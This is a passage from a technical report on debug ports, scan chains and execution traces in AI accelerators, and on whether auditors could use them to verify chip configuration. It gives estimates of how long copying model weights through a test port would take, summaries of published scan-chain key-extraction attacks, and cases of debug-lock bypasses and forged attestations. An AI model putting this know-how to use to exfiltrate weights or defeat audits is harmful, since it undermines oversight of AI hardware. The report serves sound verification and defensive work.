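The specification offers three ways to read memory, and a compliant module must support at least one. The debugger can load a short program for the halted core to run, use a command that reads memory as the core would, or use system bus access, in which the debug module reads memory itself over the chip's internal wiring. System bus access works while the core is running and may reach devices that the core can't. Vafaei, Saha and colleagues warn in *Cultivating Security* that direct access to the bus can bypass the units that protect physical memory.

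Coral's module implements only a subset of the RISC-V specification, and Google doesn't say whether that subset includes system bus access. Other designs have it. For example, Open Se Cura's *RISC-V Debug System Wrapper Technical Specification* describes a module that can reach any peripheral attached to the bus.

A debug module reads by address, unlike a scan chain. Google places Coral's data memory at addresses 10000 to 17FFF in hexadecimal and its control registers from 30000 upwards. The register at 30004 holds the address where the program starts, and the one at 30008 shows whether the core has halted or hit a fault. An auditor could read those two registers and leave the data memory alone. But the address scheme does not enforce this restriction, and the same commands would copy all 40 kilobytes. They might also reach memory outside Coral, because a debugger that controls the core could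 use the core's own connection for reading external memory.

A debug module can write data as well as read it. An operator with access to a management processor's debug module could halt the processor, change the firmware version it is about to report, and let it continue. Manufacturers can lock the module with a fuse or a key to prevent this.

### Execution traces

Halting a core shows its state at one moment. SiFive defines a trace as a record that a core emits of what it is doing in real time. To save space, trace circuits commonly record only the points where the program could have taken more than one path, and software reconstructs the rest from a copy of the program. Some can also record the data the core reads and writes.

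A trace of a management processor could show an auditor that the approved firmware actually ran, which a hash taken at start-up doesn't show. But a core that executes a billion instructions per second and emits one bit for each would produce a gigabit per second, 20 times what a 50 Mbit/s test port can carry. Chips therefore store short traces in a buffer or send them out through faster pins. The traces in Google's debugging guide for Coral come from a simulator, so they show what the design should do and can't be evidence about a particular chip.

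### How long it would take to copy the weights

A test port is slow compared with an accelerator's other connections, but it could still be fast enough to take weights out within hours. At an assumed 50 Mbit/s, reading the 640 billion bits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM would take 12,800 seconds, or about 3.6 hours. Reading the 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's more recent Blackwell Ultra would take 12.8 hours at the same speed.

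These times leave out the overhead of the debug commands. On the RISC-V port, each transfer carries 32 bits of data, 2 bits for the operation and between 7 and 32 bits of address, and the port's controller spends about five more clock cycles passing through its other states. A debug module that advances the memory address automatically can return 32 bits of data with every transfer. With such a module, the overhead raises the H100 time to between 5 and 8 hours and the Blackwell Ultra time to between 18 and 28 hours.

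Clock speed makes a bigger difference. A server's management controller can drive a test port. ASSET InterTech's *At-Scale Test* gives typical speeds of 1 to 2 MHz for controllers that drive the port in software and 16 MHz or more for those with dedicated hardware. The table assumes one bit per clock cycle and no overhead.

| Test clock | 80 GB | 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 7.4 days | 26.7 days |
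| 16 MHz | 11 hours | 40 hours |
| 50 MHz | 3.6 hours | 12.8 hours |

Even the slowest of these would be worth the wait for a thief who wants a frontier model's weights. A larger model doesn't necessarily take longer to copy, because the operator splits it across several accelerators and the thief can read them in parallel. Weights stay the same while a model answers users' requests, so a slow copy taken from a running chip would still be usable. During training they change at every step, so the thief would have to halt the chip or accept a copy that mixes weights from different steps.

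All of this assumes that the port can reach the HBM, which depends on how the manufacturer connected the debug logic. If it can, the port's low speed does not protect the weights. The speed hardly matters to an honest auditor reading the configuration, which is much smaller than the weights. Four kilobytes of settings would take less than a millisecond to transfer at 50 Mbit/s.

### Test access in running data centres

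Some data centres already run scan tests on working machines. Intel's recent Xeon processors, which are server CPUs and not AI accelerators, offer a feature called In-field Scan, designed to find cores that have become faulty with age. A scan test takes less than 200 milliseconds per core, and a self-test of the core's memories takes less than 5 milliseconds. The other cores keep working during the tests. The processor's internal code enforces a three-minute wait between scans of the same core, so even scanning as often as allowed would take up only about 0.1% of each core's time.

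Operators can't use Intel's In-Field Scan to read a core's state. Intel supplies the test patterns, and the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* explains that the software loads hashes of the tests before it loads the tests themselves. The operator gets a result of "pass", "fail" or "untested" and a code that gives some detail, but not the captured bits. This shows that scan chains can be used in a live data centre without exposing the workload, and a manufacturer might be able to build a similar check for configuration. The test currently checks for faulty circuits, not configuration, and its result appears in a file on a Linux system that the operator controls, so an auditor would need the chip itself to sign the result.

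Engineers can also debug servers remotely. ASSET InterTech's *Microsoft Project Olympus Schematics and Embedded JTAG Run-Control* describes a server design in which the management controller is wired to the processors' test port, so an engineer can halt a crashed processor and collect evidence without opening the case or attaching a cable. Intel's version, At-Scale Debug, came with safeguards. The requirements in Intel's *security-manager*, a project discontinued in 2024, call for a dedicated user account with a password for remote debugging. The controller monitors a jumper (a physical switch on the circuit board) that enables the feature, and it logs each time someone moves the jumper or opens a session.

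Remote access would save an inspector a lot of work, since one connection could reach thousands of machines. But the inspector would have to trust the operator, as with any unsigned reading that comes through the management controller. An intruder who took over the controller might also get the debug access needed to copy weights, without entering the building.

Some data-centre accelerators have the wiring for this too. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, defines a standard module on which several vendors can mount their accelerators. The draft *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* assigns five pins to the accelerator's test port and five to an optional second port. Other pins put the module into a manufacturing mode or a test mode. Another pin signals that at-scale debugging is enabled on the module and cuts off the motherboard's debug path. A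 further 15 optional pins, TEST0 to TEST14, have no description. Not every card brings its test port out to the connector. For example, NVIDIA's manual for one of its BlueField network cards lists the test pins on the card's PCIe connector as not connected.

The module specification covers the pins but leaves the circuitry behind them to each vendor, so it doesn't give the layout of the scan chains, the list of instruments or the addresses that a debug module can reach. Anyone can work these out for Coral from its published design. For a data-centre accelerator, an auditor would probably have to ask the manufacturer, which might share such details only in confidence. Intel already requires a confidentiality agreement for one of its more detailed guides to In-field Scan.

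## How scan data has exposed secret keys

Factory testers want to set and read every storage element in a chip, because faults may go undetected if some flip-flops can't be read. In a chip that uses a secret key, some of those flip-flops hold the key or values calculated from it. The 2004 Design & Reuse article *Scan design called portal for hackers* reports a complaint that the needs of testing are "in complete contradiction to security requirements". One engineer thought manufacturers could resolve this by controlling each stage of a chip's life so that the test features don't work while secrets are in use. Ramesh Karri of Polytechnic University in Brooklyn was far more pessimistic. He and two colleagues had just shown that scan data can reveal a key.

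*Secure Scan* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2005) mentions satellite-television receivers whose decryption keys could be read directly from the test port, without any analysis, which let people watch channels they hadn't paid for. A designer can prevent this by leaving the key register off the scan chain, but research since 2004 has shown that this isn't enough to protect the key.

### Keys from half-finished encryption

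Ciphers mix the input with a key over several rounds. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US standard from 1977, has a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has 10 rounds when used with a 128-bit key. The final output of AES gives no practical clue to the key. After one round, however, the input and key are only slightly mixed, and the chip holds the intermediate result in flip-flops. If those flip-flops are on a scan chain, someone can stop the chip after that round and read the result.

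The attacks compare the results of slightly different inputs, which cancels anything that stays the same. If a chip XORs two values x and y with the same unknown k, then (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y, so k cancels. This lets an attacker remove one unknown and concentrate on another.

Stopping encryption after the first round also lets an attacker work out the key one byte at a time. Changing one byte of an AES input affects only 32 of the 128 bits after that round, and the pattern of changes depends on a single byte of the key. The attacker can therefore test the 256 possible values of each of the 16 key bytes separately, for a total of 4,096 candidates. Guessing the whole key at once would mean searching 2^128 candidates, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

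Yang, Wu and Karri recovered a DES key from scan data in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard* (2004). They used pairs of known inputs to find each flip-flop's position in the scan chain, then needed three more inputs to find the key. Their AES result a year later was more worrying, because DES keys were already short enough for a machine to try them all. They reported needing 544 chosen inputs on average for AES, most to reveal the key and the rest to locate the relevant flip-flops. The key register was not on the scan chain in either attack.

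Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the cipher and the general layout of the circuit, could choose its inputs, and could switch to test mode without losing the intermediate result. The attacker also had to return the chip to the same starting state before each input. This would be difficult on a busy accelerator, where millions of unrelated flip-flops change every clock cycle. The team conceded that surrounding circuits would make the attack harder. They expected statistical analysis to overcome this but did not demonstrate it. An attacker interested in an accelerator's root of trust might avoid the problem by leaving the rest of the chip idle.

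Later work went beyond DES and AES. In *A Scan-based Attack on Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems*, Da Rolt, Das and colleagues attacked hardware for elliptic-curve cryptography, which many digital signature schemes use. Signatures matter more to an auditor than encryption does, because an operator who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its attestations.

### Compressed responses

Scan compression hides individual flip-flops from an outsider, and some engineers thought this would protect secrets as a side effect. Ege, Das and colleagues write in *Security of Countermeasures Against State-of-the-Art Differential Scan Attacks* that this claim had been made for a widely used compression tool from Mentor Graphics, a supplier of chip-design software.

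In *New Security Threats Against Chips Containing Scan Chain Structures* (2011), Da Rolt, Di Natale and colleagues tested the idea in the worst case for an attacker, where the only useful information in each reading is its parity (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s). They simulated the response to each possible value of a key byte and looked for a set of inputs that gave every value a different pattern. Thirteen inputs were enough for each byte. These give 12 one-bit comparisons, and so 4,096 possible patterns to distinguish 256 values.

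| What the attacker can observe | Inputs needed for a 128-bit AES key | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The whole intermediate result | 544 on average | Yang and colleagues |
| The whole intermediate result, with better-chosen inputs | 64 at most | da Rolt and colleagues |
| Four known bits of the intermediate result | 208 | da Rolt and colleagues |
| Only the parity of each reading | 208 | da Rolt and colleagues |

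An attacker therefore needed only slightly more than three times as many inputs when each reading gave one useful bit instead of 128. The four-bit row also shows that leaving most of the sensitive flip-flops off the scan chain isn't an adequate defence, because the attacker needs only four exposed bits, one in each of the four 32-bit groups that AES uses. Even one exposed bit makes a brute-force search 2^32 times shorter, although the remaining search would still be impractical.

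Real compression circuits also block or work around flip-flops whose values the tester can't predict, because one unknown bit could spoil a combined output. *A Novel Differential Scan Attack on Advanced DFT Structures* found that blocking these bits doesn't prevent leakage either.

### Disconnecting the chain

The simplest defence is to test the chip at the factory and then cut off the scan chain. Manufacturers can leave its pins unconnected when they package the chip, or blow fuses on them. This stops anyone who can access only the test port. Pearce and colleagues point out that someone who opens the package may still reach the chain, and that fuses and passwords can fail against an attacker with enough time and physical access.

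Disconnecting the scan chains shuts out honest users as well as attackers. An auditor would lose access, and nobody could run scan tests on a chip that fails in service. Some products also need the connection for other reasons. Ege and colleagues give the example of television set-top boxes, most of which receive firmware updates through a test port that also leads to the scan chains. A less drastic option is to put the sensitive flip-flops on a separate chain that only the manufacturer can use, as IBM did in a cryptographic processor for its mainframes.

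### Clearing state on entry to test mode

The early attacks all carried an intermediate result from normal mode into test mode. A chip can prevent this by resetting its flip-flops whenever it switches modes. Ege and colleagues judged that this gave high security against the attack they studied, because the reset leaves nothing secret in the register that the attack reads.

Researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi bypassed the reset by staying in test mode. If the key still feeds the chip's logic during a scan test, the flip-flops capture results that depend on the key, and the attacker can compare these results as before. The group also published versions of the attack that work on chips with scan compression.

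Clearing old data therefore isn't enough if the key stays connected. Yang and colleagues had already proposed a design that disconnects it. While scanning is possible, a substitute register replaces the key, and testers can fill it with any value. Once the chip loads the real key, scanning is disabled until someone turns the power off. The extra circuitry came to 412 gates on an AES design of 31,234, or 1.3%. The design also improves testing, because engineers can try many keys instead of one. A test-mode-only attack should fail, because the key is disconnected in that mode, but the design is older than that attack and its inventors didn't test it against one.

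The protection depends on a few control signals. If an attacker can disturb the chip so that scanning turns on while the real key is loaded, the key is exposed again. Yang and colleagues suggested placing several switches in series, so that one fault would not be enough to expose the key.

The power cycle is a drawback for an auditor because it erases ordinary registers, though not settings held in fuses, so a scan afterwards couldn't show how the chip was configured while it was working.

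### Scrambling and encrypting the data

Other defences leave the chain connected but try to make its output unreadable. Ege and colleagues simulated several of these defences on an AES chip with three kinds of test compression, then ran an improved attack against each combination.

Leaving part of the sensitive register off the scan chain failed to protect the key in at least 99.6% of 10,000 trials, whether the design hid a quarter, half or three quarters of the relevant flip-flops. Scrambling, which changes the order of the chain's segments, failed in all 1,000 trials. The scrambling result is less certain than it looks, because the original proposal didn't fully explain how the scrambler worked and the researchers assumed that identical test inputs would produce the same order. A scrambler that used a fresh random order each time would be harder to attack.

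They rejected a third idea without testing it. Some designs put inverters at secret places in the scan chain to flip certain bits. Since (x ⊕ 1) ⊕ (y ⊕ 1) = x ⊕ y, XORing two readings cancels the inversions, just as it cancels an unknown key.

Two defences withstood attack in the analysis. One masks every bit of the sensitive register, which takes somewhat more chip area. The other divides the chain into short pieces and, unless the user supplies the right test key, connects them in an unpredictable order that changes every clock cycle, so no two readings are comparable. The trials included neither defence, so the evidence for them is an argument about one type of attack.

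Proper encryption follows the same principle with stronger mathematics. *A Comprehensive Approach to a Trusted Test Infrastructure* (Merandat, Reynaud and colleagues, 2019) lists what it would need, including a protocol in which the chip and the tester authenticate each other, a cipher that handles an average of one bit per clock cycle, and a fresh random starting value to prevent replays. The random value also protects secrecy. Many fast ciphers XOR the data with a stream of key bits, and if two readings used the same stream, XORing them together would cancel it out.

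### Requiring a key for scan access

Scan locking scrambles the data going in and out of a chip's scan chain unless the user has a key. Much of the recent research on it aims to protect chip designs, not cipher keys. To prevent piracy, designers can add gates that make a circuit produce wrong outputs without a secret value, a technique called logic locking. Attackers usually work out that value by comparing the locked design with a working chip, which they access through its scan chain, so designers began locking the chain too.

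*DynUnlock* (Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2020) traces four such defences published within 17 months, all of which were broken. *ScanSAT* (2019) describes attacks on scan chains locked with fixed keys and with changing keys. *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (2019) describes an attack on a chip that blocks all scan output. The attack moves the secret bits to positions in the chain where they affect the chip's ordinary output pins, and reads them from those pins.

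| Defence published | How it protected the chain | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Scrambled the data with a fixed key | *ScanSAT* |
| May 2018 | Blocked scan output in normal mode and after a change of mode | *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* |
| September 2018 | Changed the key after a set number of test patterns | A later version of *ScanSAT* |
| May 2019 | Changed the key at every clock cycle | Limaye and Sinanoglu |

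The last of these looked strongest, but its changing keys came from a linear-feedback shift register. Every bit it produces is an XOR of bits from its starting value, the same linearity that makes self-test signatures unsafe as fingerprints. Limaye and Sinanoglu could therefore describe the whole arrangement as a set of logical conditions with the starting value as the unknown, and give them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy such conditions.

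They tested ten benchmark circuits with 128-bit starting values, and the solver took less than six minutes on each. It found a single answer for seven circuits and no more than 128 candidates for the other three, few enough to try one by one. They also tested the three largest circuits with starting values of up to 368 bits. The slowest case, at 336 bits, took just under 23 hours, and no case left more than 16 candidates.

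These circuits had between 160 and 1,728 flip-flops, far fewer than an accelerator has. Limaye and Sinanoglu expect larger circuits to help the attacker, because the same starting bits affect more of the data, but they didn't test anything close to the size of an accelerator. They also assumed that the attacker had the complete circuit design and a working chip. A state could probably reverse-engineer the design, but a company might struggle to get it.

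The attack doesn't work if the changing keys come from a cryptographic function or from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Limaye and Sinanoglu note that cryptographic functions take up enough area and power to limit their use for this purpose to chips that already have them. This matters less for data-centre accelerators, which already need cryptographic hardware for signed firmware and attestation.

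Newer work still relies on the older protections. *ARIANNA* (2025), a method for hiding part of a chip's design in programmable logic, assumes that designers will either blow fuses after testing or use a secure scan technique. It treats either as enough to make the attacks it reviews infeasible, but tests neither. None of the attacks described here defeats a chip that disconnects the key before scanning or one that encrypts scan data properly. Physical attacks are still possible, however. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) argues that someone with advanced failure-analysis equipment could extract a stored key by electrical or optical probing. A key that controls scan access also has to be stored somewhere, so it may be vulnerable too.

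### Small readings in an audit

Limiting an auditor to a few bits per reading does little to protect a chip's keys if the auditor can choose the chip's inputs and repeat the reading as often as necessary. In the AES results, an attacker who saw only one bit of parity per reading could recover a 128-bit key from 208 readings, or 26 bytes of data in all.

The danger comes from values that the chip calculates from a secret and an input together. Firmware versions and fuse settings aren't calculated this way, and reading them repeatedly reveals nothing new, so an auditor could read configuration registers individually with little risk of exposing secrets this way. Scanning the whole chain, or even taking a checksum of the scan, is riskier if the chip has been processing inputs that the auditor chose. The risk could extend to model weights as well as keys, although these studies tested only ciphers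 and locked circuits.

The operator could carry out such an attack more easily than the auditor, because it has the chip, chooses the inputs and can take as long as it likes. If a manufacturer enabled scan access for inspections without isolating the root of trust, the operator might use that access to recover the chip's signing key. The operator could then produce false attestations with valid signatures, so scan access added as a second check would have made the chip's own reports less reliable.

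## Locks on the debug port and how they have failed

Arm, whose processor designs are used in most phones and many other devices, warns that an intruder with debug access could steal firmware and keys, or use the device to attack others connected to it. Manufacturers therefore lock the test port and debug modules. Most of these locks are meant to stop a thief or hacker who doesn't own the chip. An auditor also has to worry about the operator, who can attach equipment to the chip in private and may hold the key to the lock.

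### Kinds of lock

| Lock | What opens it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pins | Finding the pins and attaching wires | The chip doesn't check who is connecting |
| Permanent fuse | Nothing, if it works | It also shuts out repairers and auditors |
| Password | Sending the right secret | Anyone who copies the password can use it |
| Signed message, or challenge and response | A private key | Anyone who steals the private key can use it |
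| Lifecycle state | Moving the chip to a state with open access | Chips in an open state can reach outsiders |

Vafaei and colleagues point out that passwords are simple but do little to establish who is using them. If every chip of one model has the same password, a leaked password unlocks all of them.

Challenge-response authentication avoids sending the secret. The chip sends a random number that it hasn't used before, the debugger signs it with its private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can't reuse a recording of the exchange because the next number will be different. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who reads it out can't use it to unlock the port. An attacker who could replace the public key would control the lock, so manufacturers commonly record the key, or a hash of it, in fuses.

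A lock can also give access to only part of the debug logic. In a design proposed by Vafaei and colleagues, the debugger presents a certificate, a signed file that names one chip and a level of access. Developers of secure firmware can debug the chip's security processor, but most other developers can't reach it. A small circuit blocks forbidden requests to the debug module's registers. This circuit and its certificate memory added less than 1% to the area of a small RISC-V system. The chip also proves its identity to the debugger, so an impostor can't collect the debugger's confidential code.

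### Lifecycle states

Test logic must be open for factory testing but rarely needs to be once a chip is in a data centre. Many chips therefore record their life-cycle stage in fuses, and that stage determines which locks apply. The names and number of stages vary between manufacturers, but a typical sequence has four.

| State | Who needs access | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory testers | Test and debug logic is open, and the chip holds no secrets yet |
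| Development | Firmware and hardware engineers | Debug logic is open, and the chip holds only trial keys |
| Field use | Normally nobody | Debug logic is closed or needs a signed unlock |
| Return for repair | The manufacturer's fault analysts | Debug logic reopens after the chip erases or blocks its secrets |

Because fuses are permanent, a chip in such a scheme cannot go back to an earlier state. A chip that enters the return state may never be fit for service again. An auditor probably couldn't use that state for routine inspections, because the operator would lose an accelerator each time.

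The scheme also depends on keeping track of chips in the earlier states. Azad (2019), of Google's Project Zero security team, reports that many outside researchers have acquired development iPhones with hardware debugging still enabled, which let them debug the main processor and the Secure Enclave Processor, which protects the phone's keys. They didn't have to break the lock on an ordinary iPhone, because the development phones had never entered the state in which it applies. An operator who obtained a few development accelerators could likewise study their firmware for flaws that also exist in the locked version. An auditor would want to know the lifecycle state of every chip in a sample, since otherwise identical chips can be in different states.

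### A signed unlock on AMD's Versal

AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026) outlines the signed unlock feature on AMD's Versal chips.

1. The chip's owner programs the fuses with a hash of its public key. The signed unlock is off by default, and this step turns it on automatically.
2. The chip starts in secure boot, in which it checks software before running it. The test port isn't fully enabled, but it can receive an unlock message.
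3. An engineer sends a message called AUTH_JTAG through the port. The sender must have signed it with the matching private key, using RSA or ECDSA, two common signature methods.
4. The platform management controller, which handles the chip's start-up and security, checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the controller enables the port. If it isn't, the chip can log the message and ignore it, or put itself into a secure lockdown.

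In the last step, lockdown discourages repeated attempts, but it could also let anyone who can reach the port disable the chip by sending a bad message. If a server's management controller drives the test port, an intruder on the network might be able to do this. Logging avoids this problem, but the log is useful to an auditor only if the operator can't erase it.

AMD describes a single signed message, not an exchange that begins with the chip sending a random number. Someone who recorded a valid message might therefore be able to reuse it, unless its contents prevented this, for example by naming one chip and including a value that changes each time.

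AMD explains that software that has passed the secure-boot check can also open the port, without the signed message, by enabling the full set of test-port instructions. If the chip starts without secure boot, those instructions become available as soon as the boot attempt ends, whether or not it succeeds. After a failed secure boot, access depends on how the owner set up the chip. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a chip's port is closed just because the chip supports signed unlocking.

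Who owns the key matters even more. If a data-centre operator programs its own key into the fuses, the lock keeps out everyone except the operator, which is the party being audited. The operator could unlock the port, change what the chip's firmware reports, and relock the port before an inspection.

The owner can also blow fuses that permanently remove the signed unlock, or the fuse that limits the port to the IDCODE instruction. The IDCODE limit prevents anyone from tampering with the firmware through the port, but stops an inspector from reading the firmware version or security mode through it.

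### Hidden pins and faulty password checks

Weak debug locks are common enough to have their own entry, *CWE-1191*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware mistakes maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry covers any chip that fails to check properly whether a user may access its internal registers and test modes through the debug interface. Engineers at Intel submitted it in 2019, and MITRE included it in its 2021 and 2025 lists of the most important hardware weaknesses.

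Some board designers leave the debug pins off the surface and bury their connections in the board's inner layers. According to MITRE, they do this mainly because the chip has no debug authorisation. Anyone who reaches the buried wires can therefore access the chip's internals. MITRE gives the example of a home router with a well-protected login. Someone who connects to its debug port can halt the processor before the operating system starts, bypassing the login, and then copy all of the router's firmware.

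Hiding the pins would be even less effective for accelerators on the Open Compute Project's standard module, because its published pin list includes the test port. MITRE also warns that leaving registers undocumented should not be considered sufficient security.

A debug port can require a password and still be easy to unlock. MITRE describes two faults in a processor design from a 2021 hardware-security contest. The first version of the lock allowed unlimited wrong guesses. The second was supposed to check a 512-bit secret but used only 32 bits of it and filled the rest with zeros. That left about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an attacker making 100,000 guesses per second could try in 12 hours. Both versions used a sound cryptographic function, but the surrounding logic made it ineffective.

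When the port is locked also matters. MITRE cites a product whose test port stayed open while the chip ran its built-in start-up code, which gave attackers a chance to extract encryption keys. For new designs, it recommends disabling the port or requiring authentication, and clearing keys from registers whenever the chip enters debug mode. Clearing the keys limits the damage if the lock fails and also addresses leaks of secrets through scan chains.

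### A factory key outside the owner's control

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the buyer configures after manufacture. Actel, which Microsemi later bought, launched it in 2005. The buyer's circuit design is valuable, and Actel stated in its documentation that nobody could read it back through the test port or by any other method.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported an undocumented function in the chip's test port that accepted a 128-bit factory key. With the key, they could bypass the buyer's own security settings, access the buyer's design and rewrite protected memory. They recovered the key in about a day by analysing the chip's power consumption with equipment they had developed, and estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. They found the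 same function in three related chip families.

Microsemi disputed the claim that its ProASIC3 FPGA had a backdoor. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reports that the company said no designed feature could circumvent a user's security, and that a customer's passcode protected the internal test mode. The researchers answered that customers had to program a special fuse to get this protection and that the company hadn't told them so, according to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*. They added that even then, their technique could recover the passcode within hours. Microsemi said it couldn't confirm the attack because it didn't have the researchers' equipment.

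Both sides therefore accepted that an internal test mode existed. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov says Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface, and he rejects press reports that the researchers had accused China of inserting it. The researchers' claim about how easily the key could be extracted deserves more caution, because Quo Vadis Labs, where Woods worked, owned the technique and was offering it commercially.

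The chips already sold could not be repaired. Skorobogatov says the researchers developed measures to make the attack slower and more expensive, but that only a new chip design could remove the weakness. Microsemi told eeNews Europe that its next generation of chips would use licensed protection against power analysis (*Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*).

The case shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a "debug locked" reading as proof that nobody can get in. The reading may cover only the lock that the owner knows about. Skorobogatov and Woods found the second lock by trying undocumented commands, which an inspector couldn't safely do on a working accelerator.

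### A lock that depended on correct firmware

Intel's management engine is a small processor, separate from the main one, that can keep running while a computer appears to be off. Intel reserved full debug access to it for its own engineers. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies described how to bypass this restriction in their 2017 talk *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*. A flaw in the engine's firmware let them run code that Intel hadn't signed, and that code could turn on full debug access through a USB port.

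The design relied on only Intel's signed code running on the engine. A software flaw let unsigned code run, and no independent hardware check stopped that code from opening the debug logic. Intel released corrected firmware in November 2017, but on affected machines someone able to rewrite the flash memory could restore the old version. The old firmware still had a valid Intel signature, so a signature check alone didn't exclude it.

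Ermolov and Goryachy also found a lifecycle failure. In 2018, they reported that Apple had shipped laptops with the engine still in manufacturing mode, which Apple fixed with a software update. In 2020, working with Dmitry Sklyarov, they used debug access on some of Intel's low-power processors to obtain the key that decrypts updates to the processor's internal code. A firmware flaw had given them that access, and Intel couldn't replace the exposed key with a firmware update.

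The management processors on an accelerator could have the same weakness if their firmware can open the debug logic. A lock enforced by firmware is only as strong as the weakest firmware version the chip will still run, so the auditor needs to know both which version is installed and whether the chip blocks older ones.

### Checking the target but not the debugger

Four signals in Arm processors determine whether a debugger can observe or control the processor, and whether it can do so while the processor is in its secure state. That state protects data such as keys and fingerprints from the ordinary operating system.

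The signals depend on the state of the processor being debugged, called the target, and not on the debugger's privileges. This made sense when the debugger was a separate machine connected by a cable. Starting with its ARMv7 architecture, however, Arm allowed one processor core to debug another on the same chip and kept the old signals. Ning and Zhang (2019), in *Understanding the Security of ARM Debugging Features*, showed that a core running with the operating system's privileges could use this feature to make a target core read protected memory on its behalf. The attack, which they called Nailgun, requires control of the operating system but not physical access or a software bug.

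Ning and Zhang extracted a fingerprint image from the protected area of a Huawei phone. On a development board, they recovered an AES key by tracing a single encryption. They also checked the four signals on 11 platforms and found some or all of them enabled on each. All four were enabled on the three commercial cloud servers among them, although Ning and Zhang demonstrated the attack only on phones and development boards. NIST's *CVE-2018-18068 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, lists one Raspberry Pi model and "possibly other devices".

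One development board in the survey had an even more basic fault. Connecting an external debugger automatically enabled the two signals that control debugger access to the secure state, so they did not keep the debugger out.

No single company could correct the problem everywhere, because Arm designs the signals, chip manufacturers decide how to control them, and device makers choose the settings. Ning and Zhang recommended disabling all four signals by default, letting suitably privileged software turn them on for maintenance, and restricting access to the debug registers in hardware. The chip manufacturer MediaTek told them it planned to add the hardware restriction. *Revisiting ARM Debugging Features*, a later paper by Ning, Wang and colleagues, tested a software defence that puts the debug registers behind an extra layer of memory protection. The defence stopped the attack on a Raspberry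 Pi and slowed the machine by less than 1.1%. The paper also warns that Arm's processor families for real-time systems and microcontrollers may have the same weakness.

This could matter in AI data centres, where some servers pair accelerators with Arm processors. In October 2020, more than a year after Ning and Zhang published, an Nvidia engineer asked on a firmware mailing list whether the attack affected other Arm processors and how to prevent it (Wadekar, 2020). A reply from Arm referred him to its official security guidance. His question shows that news of a debug weakness can be slow to reach engineers who need it, though it doesn't show that any Nvidia product was vulnerable.

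### Registers that the software didn't block

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at the security company Kaspersky, analysed an attack used in a real spying campaign against iPhone users. It began with an iMessage attachment and needed no action by the user. Recent iPhones have hardware meant to protect sensitive parts of memory even if an attacker can read and write the rest of the operating system's memory. The attackers bypassed this protection by writing to hardware registers that the researchers couldn't find in Apple's firmware or public source code.

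The registers made the chip write data directly, without applying the protection. Each write had to include a 20-bit check value, which the researchers first thought was a weak form of security. The hardware specialist Hector Martin later recognised it as an error-correcting code, which detects accidental damage to data. This suggested that the registers gave engineers direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory, for debugging. If so, only secrecy protected the registers. Kaspersky's researchers don't know how the attackers learned about them.

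The attackers reached the registers through software, so Apple could reduce the risk without replacing any phones. The operating system checks a list of hardware addresses before letting software use them, and Apple added the registers to that list. The circuit is still in the chips Apple had already sold, so their protection depends on the operating system enforcing the list.

Closing the physical test port wouldn't have stopped this attack or Nailgun, since neither used it. To confirm that debug access is off, an auditor would need a list from the manufacturer of every route to the debug logic, including those that software can use, and some way to detect omissions. The ProASIC3 and iPhone cases suggest that outsiders may take years to find an unlisted route.

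### Brief electrical faults

A lock can fail even if its design is correct, because an attacker with physical access can disturb the circuit that enforces it. A brief drop in the supply voltage, or a badly timed clock pulse, can make a processor skip an instruction or read a 0 as a 1. If a single comparison decides whether to open the debug port, one well-timed fault may be enough to open it. Skorobogatov and Woods found that the ProASIC3's permanent lock was vulnerable to some attacks of this kind, and reported that they took minutes. Designers usually respond by making several faults necessary. They repeat the check at unpredictable times, store the locked state as a long pattern of bits so that changing one bit doesn't unlock the chip, and add sensors that reset the chip when its voltage or clock is abnormal. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces the right fault and an attacker makes one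 attempt per second. Defeating a single check would take 17 minutes on average, and defeating two independent checks in the same attempt would take nearly 12 days. That delay might stop an intruder who has an hour in the server room, but an operator could work on its own chip for 12 days without anyone noticing.

### What another key would cost

A verification scheme might require that an auditor, as well as the manufacturer, be able to unlock an accelerator's debug port. Thieves could then steal a key from either organisation, and a government could compel either one to use its key. If each key holder has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its key, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss over ten years is about 10% with one holder and about 40% with five. The 1% is an assumption, but each added holder raises the risk whatever the true rate is.

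The damage from one stolen key depends on how many chips it unlocks. Vafaei and colleagues limit this by giving each chip its own pair of keys, so one stolen signing key unlocks only one chip. However, the central authority in their design keeps all the signing keys in one database. An intruder who copied that database could unlock every chip it covers, and a government with power over the authority could order it to approve unlocking any of them.

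Replacing a stolen key may also be difficult. The ProASIC3's owners couldn't remove the factory function without replacing the chips. A manufacturer can design newer chips to reject a cancelled key, but each chip has to receive the cancellation first. An operator who had obtained the auditor's key would have a reason to block the cancellation.

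## Signed reports of firmware, mode and debug state

An accelerator can report much of its configuration while its debug port stays locked. Many recent chips produce signed attestations, which an auditor can check without visiting the data centre. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered this since the H100. Nvidia built the feature for cloud customers who want to keep their data hidden from the server operator, so it assumed the operator might be an attacker. An auditor would assume much the same, but Nvidia didn't design the feature for audits.

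### From start-up to a checked report

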